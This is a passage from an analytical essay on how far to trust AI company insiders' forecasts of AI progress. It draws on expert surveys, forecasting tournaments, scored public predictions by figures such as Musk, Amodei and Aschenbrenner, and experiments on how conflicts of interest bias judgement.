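Economists and AI specialists disagreed more about what rapid progress would do to the economy. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3%. If exposure to unreleased models explained the disagreement, the larger gap would probably be about AI progress itself, because such models reveal more about what AI can do than about how an economy will respond. But nearly half of the AI specialists work in policy and probably have no special access to these models.

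Interviews give a stronger impression of a divide. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contrasts frontier companies with universities on the prospect of AI that automates AI research. Company participants described commercial incentives and first-hand experience of accelerating progress. Academics described a sceptical culture, which they traced to decades of unfulfilled promises and to peer review that rewards criticism. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. The divide may therefore partly reflect which questions people spend time on, and a survey that makes everyone consider the same scenario for an hour could narrow it. The interviews can't separate the effects of access, incentives and culture either, because company staff are exposed to all three at once.

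### Who answers the survey

Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations to company staff, and 30 people, a little over 1%, completed the survey. It took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which may not attract an engineer at a leading AI company. LEAP did somewhat better, with 57 of the 1,640 industry candidates on its list taking part, or 3.5%, compared with 11% of the policy researchers on its list. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of respondents.

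A low response rate adds a second selection effect to the one at hiring. Suppose half of a company's 2,000 employees expect AGI by 2030, and 1% of them answer a survey, compared with 2% of their colleagues, perhaps because they are busier. The survey will then get 10 responses from those who expect AGI by 2030 and 20 from those who don't, making the first group look like a third of the staff. If that group were instead more likely to respond because they were keener to talk about AGI, the survey would overstate their share.

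LEAP's figures suggest that both kinds of error are possible. Company staff were reluctant to respond. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI, were eager to, and made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both imbalances, for example by counting each respondent from a top company about twice, and the results barely changed. That is reassuring only if the employees who answered think like the ones who didn't, which the adjustment can't test.

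Comparing the two surveys gives some idea of how much recruitment can matter. In February 2026, LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in Karger and colleagues' sample. For AI specialists, the figures were 23% and 15%. The same kind of expert therefore differed by eight to ten points between surveys, more than the three to five points separating economists from AI specialists within each survey. Timing may account for some of the difference between surveys, because Karger and colleagues had started collecting answers four months earlier.

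Strong self-selection can occur without an employer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's estimates, before a Harvard event, of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed, and AI had advanced considerably in the meantime, but the audience's decision to attend probably explains a good part of the gap.

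Who runs a survey can also affect who answers it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from around 2013 that invited about 550 people from four groups. Two groups had attended conferences run by the survey's organisers, while most people in the other two had probably never heard of the organisers. Response rates were higher in the first two groups. Similarly, a company's staff might be more willing to answer a researcher from their own circle, who may share their views.

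### Leaders and their staff

Suppose staff are much less confident than their leaders. Leaders and engineers at the same company can use much the same models, so if access to models made the leaders confident, it should have made the engineers confident too. Leaders differ more clearly in what they gain by speaking, since it is their job to attract investors and recruits. Such a gap is therefore more likely if incentives affect what leaders say than if they don't.

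Employees with shares also profit when their company does well. If money influenced people mainly by changing their beliefs, these employees should be optimistic too. If they were cautious instead, that would suggest that incentives mostly affect public statements, or that only very large stakes change beliefs.

But the surveys have not established such a gap within any one company. Their industry respondents came from many firms, including some that build tools on frontier models but don't train any. The people who didn't respond may also be the ones who agree with their leaders.

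A gap between leaders and staff could have other causes too. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might take a well-paid job at Anthropic but probably wouldn't have helped found it, so selection probably acts more strongly on founders than on staff. Leaders also know about budgets and plans that an engineer on one team never sees. Leaders don't all agree, so comparing the average employee with the chief executive who predicts the fastest progress exaggerates the difference. In August 2025, Hassabis thought AGI might be five to ten years away, possibly at the lower end of that range, which is compatible with giving rapid progress by 2030 a fairly low probability.

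If the leaders and staff of one company answered the same questions anonymously, their answers would show whether the leaders give the same dates in private as in public. Leaders who had convinced themselves of an early date would still give it, however.

### Before, during and after

All these group comparisons share a weakness, which is that people inside and outside the companies differed before any of them started work. Separating the explanations would require following the same people over time. Researchers could ask several thousand machine learning students for forecasts every year, starting before companies have hired any of them, and keep asking as some join AI companies and some later leave. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts a different pattern:

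| Explanation | Before joining | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Future employees already give earlier dates than their classmates | The difference stays the same | The difference stays the same |
| Exposure | No difference | Dates change when employees see new models, and classmates follow once the models are public | Former employees keep what they learned, but it goes out of date |
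| Incentive | No difference | Dates move towards whatever helps the company, and classmates don't follow | Dates move back, especially after people sell their shares |

Suppose that before anyone is hired, future employees say 2034 and their classmates say 2040. Two years after joining, the employees say 2031 and the classmates say 2039. Selection can account for six years of the eight-year gap, since those existed before hiring, and working at the company can account for the other two. If the company then released its newest model and the classmates moved to 2037 while the employees stayed at 2031, the gap would return to six years, as the exposure explanation predicts.

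Real careers would be harder to interpret because people choose whether to join an AI company and whether to leave. Applicants may already be changing their minds, so the fairest comparison is with people who turned down an offer. An employee who stops expecting AGI soon may resign for that reason, and the change in her forecast would then have caused her departure rather than resulted from losing her salary.

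Two other situations would come closer to an experiment. When an AI company buys another firm, that firm's staff become insiders without having applied. A company could also give a randomly chosen half of a group of outside researchers access to an unreleased model. Those researchers would see the model without drawing a salary from the company, and any difference between the two halves' forecasts would show the effect of access.

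No survey seems to have followed people into and out of AI companies. Murphy and colleagues mention two earlier surveys that compared AI researchers' answers with the same researchers' previous answers, but these track opinion across the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts from safety research, universities and industry how various safety arguments changed their views, and the Harvard survey questioned audience members before and after the event. Hearing arguments is much weaker exposure than spending years with unreleased models.

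LEAP could do better, because it plans to survey the same people for three years and records where they work when they enrol. A member who moved from a university to OpenAI would have dated forecasts from before and after the move. But there may be only a few such moves among 339 people, and the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second.

AI companies could collect better data by asking every applicant for a forecast, then asking both the people they hired and the people they rejected again a year later. They would have to hide the answers from whoever makes the hiring decisions, since applicants would otherwise give the date they thought the company wanted.

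## How insiders' and outsiders' forecasts turned out

A listener who can count how often an executive has been right has less need to know why he believes what he does. Suppose he has said yes or no to 40 milestones, and 20 of them arrived on time. He had said yes to 18 of those 20, and also to 6 of the 20 that didn't arrive. His record gives a likelihood ratio directly:

(18 / 20) / (6 / 20) = 3

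His shares may well explain the six mistakes. But the 3 already reflects any harm the shares did, so a listener who discounts his forecasts further because he owns them counts the same fault twice. A good record can therefore outweigh an unflattering explanation of how he came to his views. This reasoning fails if his situation has changed, for instance if he made most of the forecasts before he had investors to impress.

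An executive's forecasting record has to include the times he said no. If he says yes to everything, his ratio is 1, yet he can claim to be right 90% of the time if 36 of 40 milestones arrive. Company leaders mostly announce things they expect to happen, which makes their ratio very hard to calculate. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions.

### The 2022 tournament

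The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

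Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what then happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

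The experts gave these four results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The results aren't independent, because language models generally improved faster than expected, and anyone who missed that was likely to miss all four. Together they probably favour the experts' view of AI by closer to what a single result would, somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent and each group were a single forecaster, the ratio would be about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7).

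Even that may overstate what the experts knew. They were also more hopeful than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there their optimism made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So experts may simply expect more from technology in their own field, which happened to be right for AI in 2022. This is roughly what we would expect if the selection explanation were correct.

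Other evidence suggests that people in the field do learn something. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress at first. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the machine learning researchers' forecasts had become better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters' were still too low. General optimism doesn't explain that improvement very well, because the researchers presumably had it in the first year too.

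Neither contest tested insiders specifically, because a professor of machine learning counts as a domain expert even without having seen an unreleased model. The tournament also gives some support for not deferring to anyone, since individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such an algorithm, so it might do worse on questions about AI alone.

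### A prize problem in 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven mathematics problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially help solve one, by various dates. *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% in about 2037.

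A year after the survey, in September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution by an internal AI system, with a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

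A 60% forecast for 2040 was on the right side of 50%, so the 20% forecast for 2030 is more revealing. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, as did every category of expert. People in the AI industry had no visible advantage over economists on this question. Individuals differed far more than groups did. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

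In January 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited this insider's claim as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

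In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says that he found himself forecasting "whether the CEO of Google DeepMind is a serious person or not", and that this became the biggest influence on his answer. He gave a 40% probability by 2030, about double the panel's median, and 80% by 2040.

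Hassabis's window closed in July 2026. A competitor produced the solution about two months later, so his forecast was strictly wrong, but it was a decade closer than the panel's. Deferring to him would have helped here. But he was talking about a particular project that he could see and the panel couldn't, with a date less than two years away, so this is weak evidence about his dates for AGI.

OpenAI's own staff were surprised as well. On 1 September the company set its new model to work on all six Millennium Prize problems then unsolved. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The remark also makes the achievement sound more impressive, so it isn't quite a statement against interest. If it is accurate, the people with the best access to the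 model underestimated it a week before it succeeded.

The official score may come out differently. LEAP's question depends on the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. That rules out 2027, which is why Mayland gave that year only 2%. Grigori Perelman, who solved the one earlier problem, received the award more than seven years after publication, and a similar delay now would run to about 2033. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the institute acts by 2030, the panel's 20% scores 0.64 and Mayland's 40% scores 0.36. If it takes longer, the panel scores 0.04 and Mayland 0.16, so the panel would do better even though Mayland took AI more seriously.

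### The length of a task

METR's time horizon is the length of software task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, this was already above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the other two.

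People closer to the measurements were also too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made in January, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% reliability. She had guessed 24 hours by December, while the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20. Within weeks a new model was measured at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra, who had joined METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative.

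It may be impossible to tell how wrong she was. The plausible range around that 12-hour figure was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test has few tasks that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

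Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate, based on other benchmarks, of a 26.7-hour horizon at 80% reliability for September 2026. That is nearly eight times what LEAP's experts expected for December. But Naam argues that the benchmarks are misleading. He calculates that this estimate is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which makes those horizons roughly 12 and 9 minutes.

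Benchmark tasks are tidy, come with full instructions and have answers a computer can mark. METR itself says most real work is messier and models do worse on it. Naam's comparison has weaknesses too, some of which he discusses, such as the possibility that some tasks inside the companies were impossible for anyone. Still, who was right depends on the measure. The LEAP panel was far too pessimistic in 2026 judging by the benchmarks, but a forecaster who had expected AI to handle 3.5 hours of ordinary research work would have been far too optimistic according to the companies' internal data.

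In late 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so solving two more was enough to reach the score forecast for 2030.

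### What insiders said AI would do

Company leaders rarely enter forecasting tournaments, so anyone scoring their forecasts has to collect their public statements. The table lists some well-known forecasts about AI's capabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI before he wrote the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. "AI 2027" is a detailed scenario from April 2025 whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also left OpenAI.

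| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020: AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: in three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | About right for Anthropic by his own account, wrong for the software industry |
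| Amodei, March 2025: in 12 months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed for the industry |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: "strikingly plausible" that models can do an AI researcher's or engineer's work | 2027 | Open |
| AI 2027: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | Summer 2025 | Missed, at about 75% |
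| AI 2027: a time horizon of about 4 hours at 80% reliability | End of 2025 | Missed, with 1.5 hours the record even in April 2026 |

The accuracy of Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code depends on whose code he meant. He was speaking to a general audience about the future of work, and most listeners would have taken him to mean code everywhere. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Foreseeing that was impressive, but it is a much narrower claim, and writing 90% of the code isn't the same as doing 90% of a programmer's job.

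Anthropic's forecast, made in advice to the US government, is better defined than most. It described systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use every interface available to a person at a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 go a long way towards meeting the first criterion, but the rest looks doubtful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR examined a more powerful Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. That is evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast coming true early, though it still has a year to run.

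Anthropic's forecast was also more definite than the source it cited, an essay Amodei had written in October 2024. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. Five months later, the company told the government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Someone who wanted to defer to Amodei would have done better to rely on his essay than on the company's statement.

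The misses in AI 2027 are easier to measure. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a reader noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 64% when the scenario appeared to 75% in August 2025, a gain of 11 points instead of the 21 needed to reach the scenario's forecast of 85%. By Naam's figures, the scenario's time horizons were about three times the benchmark-based estimates for the same models and more than a hundred times the horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

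The scenario's central idea, that AI would speed up AI research, has held up better. In it, by early 2026 AI makes the leading company's algorithms improve 50% faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. The two figures measure different things, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers can't check how closely the figures agree.

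These insiders tended to predict developments too early, by months in some cases and by an unknown number of years in Musk's. The tournament and LEAP forecasters tended to give dates that were too late. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would be rash, because the groups were mostly answering different questions.

### What they said about jobs and society

Forecasts about society are harder to score, and fewer of them have come due. In May 2025, Amodei warned that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment in the United States is far below that, but the forecast has more than three years left to run. Making a forecast with such a wide range of dates carries little risk, because people, including the forecaster, may have forgotten it by the end.

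AI 2027 predicts that in late 2026 the job market for junior software engineers "is in turmoil". Figures the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel lend this some support. They show that people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but only 7% by late 2025. Some panellists blamed AI, and others pointed to the wider economy. A halving of the junior share of hires could count as "turmoil" whatever caused it, so the forecast may come true even if its reasoning is wrong.

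Aschenbrenner made several claims of this kind in his essay, with mixed results. He predicted enormous investment in computing, and spending has exceeded his projections. He roughly projected that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and a generous count in March 2026 came to about $60 billion. He thought freely available models would fall behind as the leading companies guarded their methods, but Chinese developers released models that were only months behind. He also wrote that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. That forecast is unresolved, and many different arrangements could count as "some form".

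As part of his 2020 forecast, Musk said that within five years "things get unstable or weird", though not that everything "goes to hell". Those years included a pandemic, a war in Europe and the release of ChatGPT, but the prediction was so vague that it is hard to imagine any five years proving it wrong.

Insiders and former insiders have sometimes forecast society better than technology. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the results of a survey that asked for predictions about AI in 2025. The typical forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Three people from the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on public concern, which grew more slowly than most people expected. Their worst results were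 on AI benchmarks, where all three forecast more progress than occurred. Their ranking is good evidence that they are careful forecasters, but it doesn't make AI 2027's dates more credible, because they lost the most points by overestimating progress, which was also the scenario's error.

### Why the scores are hard to trust

The project reported only on staff who agreed to be named, as the three ranked forecasters did, so a colleague who came 300th could have declined and been left out. Famous forecasts have the opposite problem, in that selection makes the forecaster look worse. Suppose an executive makes 30 forecasts and gets 20 right, and newspapers later write about half of the misses and a tenth of the hits. A reader who searches for his record will find five misses and two hits, and will think he is right 29% of the time instead of 67%. The company's press office may offset this by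 publicizing his hits.

A scenario also differs from a forecast. AI 2027's authors said when they published it that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later than the story's, so treating every line as their best guess makes their forecasts look worse than they were. But a ministry official who read it in April 2025 would have remembered the date in the title, and deference depends on that impression.

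People who have tried to grade Aschenbrenner's essay disagree about what he meant. He was wrong if he meant that free models would stop being competitive, but right if he meant that the very best models would stay private. Forecasts of AGI are even more ambiguous. The 2022 tournament dealt with this by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The question can be settled, but the result will depend partly on Bostrom's judgment.

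Most of the forecasts in the tables also depend on how fast language models improve, so they are no more independent of one another than the tournament's four AI results. If progress stalled next year, the people whose forecasts have looked best since 2022 would all start getting them wrong.

None of this helps much in judging the forecasts that worry people most. The tournament's organisers had hoped to find out whether accurate forecasters held different views about existential risk, but the correlations between accuracy on the first 38 questions and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to beat humans at every cognitive task by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected this later. The AI Futures Project remarked that since forecasters had been about right on benchmarks, one might naively conclude that their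 median AGI date of 2030 was on track too, but the same reasoning would support the later dates of equally accurate sceptics.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and may show whether people who are good at five- to eight-year forecasts think differently about catastrophe. Those questions concern things like research spending and the price of hydrogen. Forecasts of human extinction are harder to check because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival would not refute either an insider who gives it 10% or a sceptic who gives it almost nothing.

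## What studies of conflicts of interest show

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2040, so listeners often ask what the forecaster stands to gain. A 2019 essay on an online forum called predictions of early AGI a scam. Its writer argued that money and status had led the people making them to deceive themselves and then others, but did not think most of them were lying.

The argument was partly economic, since optimistic founders tend to raise more money and an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is close. The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away, and his Human Brain Project won more than a billion euros of European funding but did not produce one. In the 1980s American computer scientists warned that Japan was about to overtake them in AI, and some later said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to win government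 support. The essay also argued that the field punishes doubters. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, his colleagues at MIT hardly dared to be seen having lunch with him.

One reader objected that somebody could just as easily pick examples to "prove" a bias towards late dates, or towards either American political party. If someone could have written an equally persuasive essay whichever way the bias ran, this one should change nobody's mind. The writer replied that an honest case for the opposite bias would have been weaker, and that courts hear cases even though people can argue for anything, because some cases are stronger than others. The writer may be right about the direction of the pressure, since investors do pay more for technology that will arrive soon. But a handful of anecdotes can't show how strong the pressure is, which determines how much to discount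 a forecast. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which counts against the late dates but doesn't settle whether incentives influenced the early ones.

Researchers in law, accounting and medicine have measured how much interests distort judgement.

### Saying, believing and choosing

A conflict of interest can affect what a listener hears in several ways. An executive might say something he doesn't believe. He might come to believe whatever is profitable. Or he might report his findings honestly, but his company's interests might have determined which questions anyone investigated.

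Researchers can test whether people believe what they say by asking them for a private answer and paying them for accuracy. If the bias disappears, people were only saying what suited them. To show that an interest changed what people believe, researchers also have to assign the interest at random. Practising lawyers tend to overrate their own side's chances, but as Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so selection could also explain their bias. Detecting a biased choice of questions requires comparing whole bodies of research, ideally including unpublished studies.

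### People who receive a side at random

The best-known experiments ask people to predict the outcome of a lawsuit. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. They assigned each student to play the plaintiff or the defendant, and rewarded guesses close to the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. Under ordinary conditions, plaintiffs guessed an average of $21,783 more than defendants, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle, although delay cost both sides money.

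The students had a reason to guess accurately and none to exaggerate, so they probably believed their guesses. An earlier experiment with the same case, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), varied when people learned which side they were on. People who knew their side before reading the file settled less often than those who learned it afterwards, which suggests that having a side affects how people read the evidence.

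Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated that experiment. Their results were in the same direction, but the effect on settlement was so much smaller that a Bayesian analysis favoured there being none. They still called the replication successful. The bias in beliefs shrank somewhat less, to about half its original size according to Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) in *Self-Persuasion*.

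Spamann's experiment involved no money. It had 391 law students take part in mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case, most of them after half an hour of reading or less. More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The share among students who had played the judge fell in between. Reminding some students to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect.

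The students made their predictions after the argument was over, when they had nothing to gain from favouring their side. Incentives may therefore not be the only thing that distorts judgement. An engineer who owns no shares in their AI company but regularly defends its plans to friends could be biased in the same way. So could a professor who has spent years arguing that large language models are a dead end.

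### Auditors and agents

Auditors have a professional duty to be impartial, but the companies they audit are also their clients. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five difficult, hypothetical cases. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

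The difference of eight percentage points is modest, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, showed no statistically significant difference. But the effect may be larger in practice. The auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction, and they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". The client was also imaginary, so they did not risk losing its business.

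The second experiment separated public statements from private beliefs. Buyers and sellers negotiated over an invented company, each with an agent to advise them. The agents then valued the company in a report that only the experimenters would see, and earned a bonus if their figure was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. This $7.8 million gap was slightly larger than the gap between the prices they had recommended openly, so privacy and a reward for accuracy did not make the agents impartial.

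The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this kind of process "moral seduction", in which professionals don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If AI executives are like these agents, their sincerity is poor evidence that they are unbiased.

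Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the prospect of future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, but with only 56 agents across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Even agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients, so removing a financial stake may not remove the bias.

### Debaters and fundraisers

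Students who play a role for an hour may differ from experienced professionals. Schwardmann and colleagues therefore studied 473 competitors at international debating tournaments, where the organisers assign sides at random and give the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain statements were to be true and offered cash prizes for accuracy. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, for example, debaters judged how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

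Debaters rated facts that suited their side as more likely to be true, and the two sides' estimates differed by about 7 percentage points. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly narrow either gap. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not clearly narrow them either, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some effect. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts but just as biased about their side's chances of winning.

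These effects were about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues used for comparison. The researchers suggest that the laboratory effects may be larger because those studies used especially divisive topics or because journals prefer large effects. Anyone who applies the laboratory results directly to AI executives is therefore likely to overestimate the bias from briefly taking a side.

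*Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment closer to what executives do when they raise money. People took an intelligence test and then bet on their own performance. Those who knew they could earn money by convincing others of their ability became more confident themselves, by about 6 percentage points according to a comparison by Schwardmann and colleagues. The same comparison includes a study of 99 people in which a commission for recommending an investment made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. A chief executive about to meet investors might similarly convince himself of an earlier date.

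### Stock analysts and drug trials

Stock analysts are a useful comparison because their forecasts are public and their banks often do business with the companies they rate. In 1999 the economists Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that shares of newly public companies did worse when recommended by analysts at the bank that had taken the company public than when recommended by other analysts. The analysts may still have been sincere, since a bank might choose clients it honestly overrates.

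In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar later found a way to distinguish sincere optimism from deliberate exaggeration. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should give both very positive recommendations and high earnings forecasts. Many analysts instead combined very positive recommendations with cautious forecasts, which suggests that they were saying things they did not believe. A listener could look for similar mismatches in AI companies, such as between OpenAI's talk of AGI and its revenue projections.

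The best evidence about the choice of questions comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device studies found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method and somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment).

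The difference may therefore come from decisions that such checks don't cover. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also choose to sponsor drugs that it expects to work, in which case some of the difference reflects knowledge rather than bias. The review can't show how much each of these contributes, because sponsors weren't assigned to drugs at random.

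An AI company could mislead outsiders in the same way without reporting any false numbers. If it tested its models mostly on programming problems, where progress is fast, and rarely on managing a confused customer over several weeks, its staff would see a steady run of impressive results and might honestly forecast an early date. A list of the tests the company decided not to run or publish would help, but better methods within each test would not correct the problem.

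Choosing what to look at can also change what people believe. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters came up with more arguments for their own side than for the other, and that this explained part of their bias. The debaters had spent their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for that. Similarly, an engineer whose job is to remove obstacles to better models may know far more about how an obstacle could be overcome than about why it might remain.

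### From a bias to a correction

Some of these results give estimates of k, the chance that someone says yes whatever the truth. If a share k of Spamann's students predicted a win for their own side and the rest ignored their role, the gap between the two sides would equal k, which must have been above 0.3. If the auditors working for the investor were neutral, the auditors working for the company had a k of about 0.1.

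In the earlier example, a disinterested judge who is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when she says yes. The same judge would have these ratios with a bias as large as in the experiments:

- k = 0.1: ratio 1.39, which moves a listener from 20% to 26%.
- k = 0.3: ratio 1.24, which moves the listener from 20% to 24%.

Without the bias, the listener would have moved to 27%. Biases of this size are a reason to move less, but not to ignore the speaker.

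Opposing biases can also partly cancel out. The two groups of agents' private valuations averaged $13.7 million, close to the experts' $14 million, although each group was far off. The biases offset each other because the agents on both sides had read the same file and were biased to a similar degree. AI forecasters don't divide into two such groups, because no group would gain from AGI arriving late as clearly as a company's shareholders would gain from it arriving early.

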